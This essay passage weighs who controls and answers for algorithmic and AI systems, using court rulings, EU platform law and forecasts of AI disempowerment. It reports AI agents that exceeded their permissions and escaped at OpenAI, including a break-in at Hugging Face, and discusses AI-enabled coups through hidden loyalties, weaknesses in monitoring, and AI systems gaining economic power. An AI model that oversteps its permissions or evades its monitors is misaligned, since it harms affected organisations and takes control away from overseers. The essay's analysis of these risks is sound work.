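Describing the trap may also make it worse. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money. Similarly, if every laboratory is sure that the others won't slow down, they all race, and each can then point to the others as proof that it had no choice.

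## How courts and regulators assign responsibility

A firm can tell the public that it had no choice without anyone having to rule on whether that is true, but a court must decide who pays. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused his application because its actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow refunds after the journey.

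Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided Moffatt v. Air Canada in February 2024, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

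Rivers did not need to know why the chatbot had made a mistake, because Air Canada had put it on the site and a customer had reasonably relied on its answer. The airline would probably have lost for the same reason if the mistake had appeared in a printed leaflet.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame.

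If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the break-in of July 2026, AB 316 would bar OpenAI from defending itself by saying that its agents had picked the target on their own. OpenAI could still argue that it had taken enough care because nobody had foreseen such an attack, but it would then have to explain why its staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

Some courts have reached a similar result without a special statute. According to DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, judges in Munich held that Google can be directly liable for false answers in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it shows with search results. They reasoned that a summary is content in its own right and does more than display or link to results.

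### When ranking counts as control

A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own software, but most of what a feed shows comes from users. Under the EU's 2000 Directive on electronic commerce, a host (a company that stores information at a user's request) is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, if it acts promptly once it finds out. The EU's Digital Services Act now contains the same exemption.

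On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, explained when a company that uses an algorithm stops being a host. The question arose in a dispute over France's power to forbid navigation services, for a limited time and within a limited area, to pass on users' messages about alcohol and drug tests and certain police operations. Coyote System, a French company whose service relays such messages between drivers, asked France's Council of State to annul the decree on these bans. The Court heard its case together with one in which WebGroup and another Czech company objected to French age checks on their pornographic websites. The judges allowed France to impose such rules on companies in other EU countries only through decisions aimed at particular services, and normally only after asking the company's home country to act (Sousa, 2026,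 *CJEU*).

According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), a host keeps its exemption from liability only if its role is neutral, which means that its conduct is "merely technical, automatic and passive" and gives it neither knowledge of the stored information nor control over it. Either knowledge or control is enough to lose the exemption, so a company that controls the information loses it even if the process is so automated that no employee ever learns what the information is.

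The judges then held that a company can exercise control through an algorithm. García Vidal (2026), in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, stresses that if the company has fixed in advance the conditions under which information reaches other people, it does not matter that nobody there later promotes, changes or deletes a particular item.

The judges also held that a company may sort information into categories and index it so that people can find it, but goes too far when its algorithm determines, in the interest of the company or its service, under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the information appears. The table applies this test to three invented services and to Coyote's.

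| Service | What its software does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A site where people store files and share links to them | Stores each file | Exempt |
| A site for second-hand furniture | Groups the advertisements by town and type | Exempt |
| A feed that earns money from advertising | Puts posts that will keep people scrolling at the top | Not exempt |
| Coyote's warnings | Combines drivers' reports, drops unconfirmed ones and sends out the rest | For the French court to decide |

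According to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, the judges left the decision on Coyote to the Council of State. Their adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, thought Coyote's algorithm did more than relay messages, because it produced a new body of information from them.

A company that loses the exemption is liable only if someone shows that the material broke a law and that the company is legally responsible for it. EU countries may not require hosts to monitor everything they store, but a company that controls the information loses that protection too.

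The hardest cases will fall between indexing and ranking. Listing the "most relevant" sofas first helps a shop's customers find what they want, but it also helps the shop sell sofas. Any platform can say its ranking improves accessibility, so judges will have to decide whose interest the ranking mainly serves.

This legal idea of control requires much less than the definition by Chin and colleagues, under which an owner is in control only if she can reliably reach her goal. By the test of June 2026, Facebook controlled what people saw in 2018 because its point values determined the order of the posts, whether or not it got the conversations it wanted. A company whose own engineers couldn't understand its learned model would also be in control, so nobody can escape responsibility by choosing a system too complicated to explain.

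### Fake advertisements in Frankfurt

A court in Frankfurt applied the new test to Meta three months later. The operator of Finanzfluss, a German financial website, and its founder had sued because strangers used their logo and his face in advertisements for apparently fraudulent investments. They reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of them, according to CNA's *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook*.

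Those reports would have made it difficult for Meta to claim that it did not know about the advertisements in them. But in their ruling of 16 September 2026, the judges held that Meta could not rely on lack of knowledge at all, because it controls content through its algorithms and advertising practices, unlike a service with a purely chronological feed. That reasoning also covers advertisements that nobody has reported. The judges ordered Meta to remove the fakes, pay damages and disclose what it had earned from them. Meta could also have to pay up to €250,000 for each further fake, according to the headline *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026). Meta disagreed with the ruling and pointed to its efforts to detect and remove such material. The ruling is not final.

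Meta runs the auction that decides which advertisements people see, so it determines their order. It is less clear whether Meta can reliably keep out swindlers who change a few words and open a new account, and the judges in this case did not have to decide that.

### What liability may do to speech

The European ruling alarmed defenders of online speech. In *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that legislators created the exemptions so that companies would not monitor everything people write or delete lawful posts as a precaution.

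Without an exemption from liability, a platform can have a financial reason to remove posts that are probably lawful. Suppose it sees a 2 per cent chance that a post is unlawful and would have to pay €5,000 if it were. Showing the post would cost the platform €100 on average and earn a few cents from advertising, so the platform would do better to remove it. With the exemption, the platform can leave the post up until somebody complains.

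Schmon's legal objection is that every host has some control over what it stores, so if that were enough to lose protection, hardly any host would keep it. He thinks a company should lose protection only when it controls the content itself and makes it its own. He also notes that in an earlier case, YouTube and Cyando, the same court assumed that a site which ranks and recommends videos could still be a host, though he concedes that the judges were mainly discussing knowledge. His better evidence is that, while negotiating the Digital Services Act, lawmakers rejected proposals to remove protection from platforms that optimise or promote users' posts. They instead gave those platforms duties to manage the risks of their recommender systems.

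Wesley Horion, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the same unlawful post could now have different consequences depending on whether a platform hosts it neutrally or promotes it algorithmically. A platform might avoid some legal risk by keeping a doubtful post online without recommending it. Authors could still publish, but few people would see their posts. Platforms could also return to chronological feeds, but the volunteers who tried one on Facebook in 2020 saw more untrustworthy content.

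The French dispute was about a navigation service, and EFF suspects that this unusual service influenced the judges. Later judgments may therefore treat social networks more leniently, but the judges in Frankfurt ruled before that question was settled.

### Whose speech a feed is

The protection is broader in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what other people post on it. American judges have therefore asked whether a company's recommendations are its own speech or other people's.

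The Supreme Court touched on responsibility for platforms' moderation choices in Moody v. NetChoice in July 2024, a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, so the First Amendment protects its choices. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

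Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about cases it had set aside. In one, an algorithm just shows each person whatever it predicts that person will like. In another, a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which ones are hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made any expressive choice in that second case. She did not answer, and her opinion does not bind other judges, but it implies that a firm's claim to be speaking weakens as it hands more of the judgement to software.

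The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on Moody in Anderson v. TikTok eight weeks later. Nylah Anderson died in 2021, at age ten, after imitating a video that TikTok recommended in her feed. It showed people choking themselves until they passed out. A trial court had ruled that Section 230 barred her mother's claims, but the appeals judges revived some of them. They reasoned that if arranging a feed is the platform's own expression, then TikTok's recommendation was its own speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for the speech of others. They did not decide whether TikTok was to blame. They also noted that if Nylah had searched for the video, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's material. European judges drew a similar boundary between ranking and indexing two years later.

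Platforms call a feed their own speech when a state tries to regulate it and other people's speech when a parent sues. These positions seem inconsistent, but platforms can reasonably reply that newspapers also choose which letters to print, and that a legislature can protect such choices even though they are expressive. The Fourth Circuit took roughly this view in February 2025, when it held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people in a church in Charleston in 2015. Whether the law protects a recommendation may therefore depend on where in the country someone sues.

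### Autoplay before a jury

Young people in California have sued social media companies over features the companies built, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, rather than over the posts people see. In March 2026, in the first such case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman known as KGM $6 million. iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like* reports that half was compensation and half was punishment. The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30 per cent to Google, YouTube's owner ($1.8 million). It found that Meta had failed to warn users properly about Instagram's dangers, that Google had been negligent in how it designed or ran YouTube, and that the apps had been a "substantial factor" in KGM's mental health problems.

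A substantial factor need not be the only cause or the largest one. The jurors had to find only that a careful company would have acted differently and that Meta's failure to do so contributed to the harm, not that Meta could have kept KGM well. Both companies appealed in July, so the result may change (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

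Thousands of similar cases are pending, and the companies have settled several just before trial. At the end of October, Meta settled with the second of two teenagers whose joint trial was about to start, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had harmed children, which led to penalties of $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). In October 2026, a judge there added $25 billion in a separate case about misleading users. The Korea Times reports that Meta will appeal.

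Of Meta's settlements, the one with the states changes its product most. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the terms, which include payments of up to $17 billion over ten years, though press reports put the maximum at $18 billion or more. For users under 18, Meta must limit use to two hours a day and block the apps between midnight and six in the morning, unless a parent lifts these restrictions. It must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed without personalised ranking. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and may report concerns to the states' attorneys general. A federal judge signed the judgment on 26 August 2026, giving Meta six months to change the apps, according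 to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

Meta agreed to lower the daily limit from two hours to one and to run the nightly block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other social media platforms accept similar terms. That condition fits the competition view, since a teenager whom Instagram locks out at 8 p.m. can open TikTok. But Meta accepted the two-hour limit without that condition, so competition did not stop it from agreeing to some limit.

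Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy advocacy group, objects in the group's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta still earns nearly all its money by selling attention to advertisers. A time limit does reduce how much of a teenager's attention Meta can sell. A teenager who spent three hours a day on the apps would see about a third fewer ads if her parents left the limit in place. Kopp's criticism is stronger for adults, whose feeds the settlement does not change.

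### A person with authority to say no

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have the right not to be subject to a decision that seriously affects them if it is based solely on automated processing. A firm can try to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm what the software proposes.

Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts had been closed for alleged fraud challenged the closures in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. In related rulings the same day, it ordered Uber to tell drivers more about how some of its automated decisions worked, and did not accept trade secrecy as a general reason to refuse. The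 Dutch regulator's fine of August 2026 concerns a similar dispute.

The EU's highest court extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a customer's credit score, and a bank then decides whether to lend. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they considered real authority as well as formal authority. The bank had the formal right to decide, but in practice a poor score led it to refuse the loan.

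The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who work through apps. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It contains a presumption that a platform worker is an employee where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform must prove otherwise. Its rules on software include the following:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
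- The worker can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.
- The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

If Umair Ayyub had delivered in Lisbon under such a law, Uber Eats's reviewers would probably have failed the requirement of authority because they were limited to five permitted matters. The protection for overseers addresses the fear of blame that Niu describes. But a firm can still technically comply with the directive by using a tired employee who closes forty accounts an hour. Whether she is free to refuse will depend on her caseload and on whether anyone checks how often she refuses.

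### Liable without being in control

An employer normally has to pay when one of her employees injures a pedestrian while making a delivery, even if she trained him well. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger must pay for the harm it causes if it escapes, however good the fence was. Lawyers call the employer's liability vicarious and the keeper's strict. Neither requires proof that the defendant could have prevented the accident. Legislators and judges impose such liability to compensate victims and to give whoever profits from an activity a reason to make it safer.

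A ruling against a firm is therefore strong evidence of who is legally responsible for a system, but weak evidence of who controls it. Air Canada lost because it had been careless about a chatbot on its own website, and Meta lost in Frankfurt because its software orders what people see. Both companies would have lost even if they had found their systems very hard to control.

A court may dismiss a claim under Section 230 even if the platform could remove the post in a second, because Congress decided that users should not be able to sue over it. The dismissal is therefore not a finding that the platform was powerless.

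The facts that judges establish are better evidence than their verdicts. The Australian tribunal's finding that software alone had produced Ayyub's warnings, for example, bears directly on how the system worked. What a firm does after it loses can reveal even more. Meta can certainly switch off notifications at ten o'clock, but the settlement also requires it to answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and to identify users under 18, many of whom will lie about their age. If Meta spends heavily on these tasks and still fails, that will be much stronger evidence for the loss-of-control view than the New Mexico penalties.

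Liability can also give a firm control that it did not have before. Suppose that Ladle's software wrongly closes eight uphill couriers' accounts each month, and a new law entitles each of those couriers to €1,500. Ladle would then owe €12,000 a month, so spending €30,000 to add road gradients to the model and retest everything would pay for itself in about two and a half months. Before the law, the owner had no reason even to find out that the gradients were missing.

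### A company of its own for an AI agent

Air Canada's argument would look less remarkable if legislators had made chatbots separate legal persons, as they have done with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would have to compensate for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because the status could let manufacturers avoid liability. The idea did not become law.

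*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a more detailed proposal for AI agents: a new kind of corporation that people would own and an AI would run. The corporation could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. One aim is to help victims. An agent can copy itself or disappear, so someone it has defrauded may be unable to establish which agent was responsible. A corporation would give the victim a registered name to sue and assets to claim against.

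How much the victim recovers depends on those assets. If an agent's corporation holds €50,000 and causes €400,000 of harm, the victim bears the other €350,000 unless the law requires insurance or makes the owners pay the rest. An owner who put too little money into the corporation would turn the manager's excuse into a valid legal defence. Ordinary companies have the same problem, and judges can sometimes make shareholders who abused the corporate form pay.

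Giving an AI a corporate form might do more to compensate for harm than to prevent it. A fine deters Air Canada because the people who run it want to keep the money. It would not deter a program that wants nothing, though it might lead the program's owners to choose a safer one. An AI that tried to protect its corporation's money would be easier for the law to influence, but unlike Ladle's software, it would be pursuing an aim of its own.

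## Which view predicts better

A court can make a firm pay for what its software did without deciding who controls the software. Answering that question requires predictions that could turn out wrong. The owner-power, loss-of-control and competition views have lasted partly because their holders mostly explain events afterwards, when almost any explanation fits.

The table turns each view into answers to five questions. The last column gives the answer that the cases up to October 2026 support.

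| Question | Owner-power view | Loss-of-control view | Competition view | Record to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the gains? | Owners, and they keep them | Owners at first, but with growing losses that they tried to prevent | Customers, because rivals undercut a firm that keeps much for itself | Mostly owners (Google, Meta, Uber), but not at Zillow |
| Does a system follow its owner's changes? | Yes, roughly as she ordered | Less and less closely, with damage elsewhere | Yes, but she soon changes it back to match her rivals | Feeds mostly do; chatbots and agents less reliably |
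| Who sets the objective? | The owner, so a new owner can set a different one | The owner sets one and the system in effect pursues another | The market, so all firms end up with much the same one | Owners, though TikTok's rise put Meta under pressure |
| Do owners try hard to restrain their systems and fail? | Seldom, and more money or care solves it | More and more often | Seldom, because they dare not try for long | Hardly ever before 2026, and at least once since, at OpenAI |
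| Can outsiders find somebody responsible? | Yes, usually a manager or an executive | The firm, but nobody in it who understood the system | The firm, which can show that any rival would have done the same | The firm, usually; one particular person, seldom |

Workers' losses don't prove that owners gained. After 2023, Uber's drivers earned less per hour while Uber kept more for each hour they drove. But a delivery firm that cut couriers' pay and passed the whole saving on to customers would fit the competition view.

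Outsiders can hold a firm responsible only if they learn that something happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty to report incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face has important limits. It mentions two other incidents, one in May 2026 at RubyGems, a store of code for programmers, and one in June at an Australian government health portal. Both happened before the Hugging Face break-in but came to light after it.

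### Why most events fit all three views

Suppose Ladle's software starts paying couriers less on wet evenings. Profits rise, and nobody at the firm can explain exactly why the model did it. Someone who thinks owners gain will point to the profits, someone who fears a loss of control will point to the missing explanation, and a believer in competition will point to the rival across town that already pays less. All three expected something like this, so the case gives them little reason to change their minds.

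Under Bayes' rule, an event should change the odds between two views by the ratio of its probabilities under each view. If the pay cut had a 90 per cent chance under the owner-power view and an 80 per cent chance under the loss-of-control view, the ratio is 1.125, so somebody who started at even odds should now favour the owner-power view by 1.125 to 1. Ten such events would bring the odds to 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1, but only if the events were independent, and stories about the same handful of firms are not.

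Suppose a firm spends a year trying to remove a fault that is costing it money, and fails. If the chance of this was 60 per cent under the loss-of-control view and 10 per cent under the owner-power view, this one event multiplies the odds in favour of the loss-of-control view by six, which outweighs the evidence from the ten pay cuts.

The views can be compared when a system does something its owner does not want. While the software makes money, an outsider can't tell whether the owner is steering it or is merely content with where it goes. Once it harms something she cares about, her response helps show which. She may correct it without giving up much, as the owner-power view predicts. She may try hard to correct it and fail, or she may know how to correct it but leave it alone because a rival would take her customers.

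Many of the famous cases are weak evidence by this standard. The feed was serving Facebook's interests when its executives turned down their staff's fixes, so the refusals don't show whether the company could have changed the feed if it had badly wanted to. Zillow lost money, but for months its managers were raising the algorithm's prices themselves.

Better tests come from the Facebook posts that stayed at the top after staff had demoted them, Grok's praise of Hitler and the two escapes by OpenAI's agents. Facebook fixed its fault with a small repair, but the other two companies had to stop their systems, and OpenAI's first repairs failed. The owner-power view has therefore predicted well for software that ranks things and noticeably worse for software that writes or acts. That conclusion rests on few cases, and nearly all those that count against the view come from two companies.

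The cases that reach the public are also an unrepresentative sample. Chatbots that follow new instructions correctly don't make headlines, so the news exaggerates how often steering fails. But firms that cannot fix their own software have good reason to keep quiet, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

### Gains first, dependence later

The owner-power and loss-of-control views could both be right at different times. Owners might gain from their systems for years and, because the gains are so large, come to depend on systems they can no longer check or replace. If so, years of profit are poor evidence that owners will stay in control.

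AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for this in detail in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a response to people who expect humanity to live comfortably as shareholders while AI systems do the work. As a warning, he cites the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years of the Industrial Revolution even though it had owned nearly all the capital and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment.

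Millidge gives several reasons why, as wealth shifted from fields to factories, owning the old kind did not guarantee owning the new. Investors could not protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could hardly get into. Many of these firms took one small loan and then grew out of their own profits. Landlords could take almost everything a tenant farmer produced because they knew what a field would yield. They did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so they charged an ordinary rent and the industrialist kept the difference. Millidge expects AI systems that trade on their own account to gain in the same way from human investors who can't tell what a new business is worth.

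The leak need not be large. Suppose that people own all the capital, that the economy doubles again and again, and that in each doubling a fraction *ℓ* of the growth on people's capital ends up with AI systems. People's wealth then grows by a factor of 2 − *ℓ* while total wealth doubles, so after *n* doublings their share is

(1 − *ℓ*/2)ⁿ

If *ℓ* is 0.2, people own about 35 per cent of everything after the economy doubles ten times, although they are 357 times as rich as at the start. If *ℓ* is 0.01, they still own 95 per cent. Ten doublings take two hundred years if the economy doubles every twenty years, but only twenty years if it doubles every two. This is why Millidge thinks fast growth is dangerous to people who already own things.

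Millidge's last reason is the most relevant to firms in 2026. Shareholders already have little control over a company, because its managers know far more about it and care more about it than an investor with stakes in hundreds of others. AI managers would know even more and act faster. Millidge concludes that people could lose practical power well before they lost ownership. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they would lose real authority while keeping formal authority.

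He expects most people to live better than they do now, and he thinks the change could take many decades or even centuries, with political power outlasting economic power. He also admits that firms have little direct economic reason to build agents that work for themselves when they could build obedient ones. This weakens his argument considerably, because *ℓ* is zero if every AI system's earnings go to its owner.

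Readers made related objections when Millidge reposted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site. One observed that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the few who survived as a landed class, and that nobles had once been several per cent of the population in some countries. A third reader's objection, which is harder to answer, was that if engineers could make AI systems reliably loyal, the owners of those systems would be in a very different position from the aristocrats. It would be as if a fixed share of all industrialists and workers had devoted their lives to enriching the aristocrats, and the owners would keep most of what they had.

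Others expect the reverse of the decline Millidge predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay from the blog No Set Gauge that forecasts permanent inequality. On this forecast, once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can rise by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, everyone's capital grows at the same rate and everyone's share of the total stays as it is today. *ℓ* is then zero and stays there.

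The first decade of the AI boom looks more like Millidge's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which old owners lost ground to new ones, than like a freeze. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed in 2014. The new fortunes have gone to human founders and investors, as they did in the nineteenth century, but this doesn't settle whether the next new owners will be AIs.

### Control that stays with people

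Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not think there has to be a second stage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without taking decisions away from people. They describe a future in which control is "primarily in the hands of people and organizations" and controlling AI is a growing part of people's jobs. They expect change to be slow because firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. They present this as the median outcome and don't claim to be certain.

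Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs, since American unemployment was below 5 per cent and even occupations that seemed exposed to automation were growing, but he disagreed about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker, unlike a bank or a hospital, need not wait for an organisation to adapt. But they say restricting who may have powerful models gains a few months at most, because openly released models follow closely behind the best ones. They would rather spend money on protecting hospitals, power grids and small agencies, and concede that governments have been bad at this.

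One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a tool like earlier ones, and thinks that controlling it will take technical breakthroughs. Another, in the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions what "control" means, because he or she understands Narayanan to allow that AI could take over most of the decisions of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. If an executive who makes few decisions still counts as in control, the control that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is something like that of the shepherd with his dog. Their forecast then depends on whether Cook could notice a bad outcome and change course, and counting his decisions would not show that.

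Their "people and organizations" could also mean everybody or almost nobody, since forty executives in charge of obedient systems would satisfy the forecast.

Tom Davidson, the critic of gradual disempowerment, examines that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers and officials to obey, and AI systems could do the work of those who refuse. The paper identifies three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. An insider could give AI systems hidden loyalties that remain when the army or the civil service uses them. A small group could have sole use of AI abilities, such as hacking or military planning, that nobody else can match. The paper recommends that developers make models refuse to help with a coup, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several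 groups share access to the strongest systems.

All of this fits the owner-power view in its most extreme form. The systems do what the people controlling them intend, so better control makes matters worse when the wrong person has it. Hidden loyalty also complicates the tests in the table, because a firm whose system ignored its instructions might conclude that the AI was out of control when an engineer was secretly controlling it. Grok's remarks about South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change, are a mild example of the same confusion.

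It matters how long one group can keep an ability to itself. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about a powerful Anthropic model, predicts that competitors and eventually open models will catch up, which agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan. That would shorten any monopoly. But the post concludes, more gloomily, that a smaller group would then be enough to disrupt a government at a critical moment.

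### Measures from inside a laboratory

If owners are gradually becoming dependent on AI, the AI laboratories should be among the first, because they have the newest systems and face few of the obstacles that slow down other firms. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research group Epoch AI designed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

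Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. The company may also benefit from a high figure, which impresses investors and supports its call to slow the industry down. Still, the rise over six months is too large for most of these doubts to explain away.

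The index measures delegation, and an owner can delegate a great deal without losing control. Anthropic's figures on supervision are better evidence about control. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked each action before an agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. It passed about 50 of those a week to people, or roughly one for every one or two million records.

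A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses harmful actions. The second possibility deserves attention because outside evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic could test its monitor and reviewers with planted harmful actions, as Ladle could test its clerk with absurd assignments.

Newer Anthropic figures, reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Agents' working hours overtook people's in March 2026, and by August agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. Yet agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. People at Anthropic are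 spending more of their day controlling AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted people would.

Longer waits also make it more tempting to remove them. An agent that waits for 80 per cent of a ten-hour session works for two hours, so a rival that removed every wait could finish the task up to five times as fast. The gain is smaller when one employee runs many agents at once, because some can work while others wait. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits Anthropic's output, so review is the obvious place to save time.

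Anthropic's junior technical hiring also fell, from 27 per cent to 9 per cent. Beginners who write routine code become the experienced engineers who can spot subtle mistakes in other people's code. A laboratory that stops training beginners might supervise its systems well for five years and then have too few engineers to continue. Owners could enter Millidge's second stage this way without deciding to.

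### Signs to watch for

Meta's settlement with the states could provide evidence for the owner-power view. If Meta can meet the harder terms, such as identifying users under 18, on an ordinary budget, its earlier failures will look like choices. At the AI laboratories, the view would gain support if agents did more of the work while escapes became rarer and owners repaired faults without withdrawing the product. Anthropic describes one version of this future in *When AI builds itself*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, people in that scenario keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Such a firm would have 9,900 fewer employees who might refuse an order or leak a document, so its owner would be more powerful than Zuckerberg or Musk is today.

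The loss-of-control view would gain support if Meta tried hard to meet those terms and failed, or if the same fault kept returning after serious repairs. If OpenAI's next two or three models exceed their permissions as GPT-6.1 Astra did, despite training meant to prevent it, carelessness will be a much less likely explanation. The view would also gain support if firms took longer to notice trouble than OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

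The settlement comes close to testing the competition view, because Meta's stricter one-hour limit depends on other platforms accepting similar terms. If they accept and Meta adopts the limit, competition was probably part of what held it back. The joint slowdown that Amodei proposed would be a similar test for the laboratories. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic will give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. If every leading laboratory does this, each will be able to see what the others are doing. If they then slow down together, competition had trapped them, but if they keep racing when they could trust one another to stop, ambition is the better explanation.

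Testing the two-stage view requires measuring, over several years, how much work owners hand over and how many planted faults their staff still catch. Anthropic plans to publish the first measurement regularly, and its evaluators would be well placed to collect the second. If delegation rises from 26 to 60 per cent and staff still catch nine in ten planted faults, owners are delegating as the shepherd does. If the catch rate falls to five in ten, that would suggest the second stage had begun, even in a year of record profits. A laboratory could also switch off its agents for a week and see which systems its staff can still repair.
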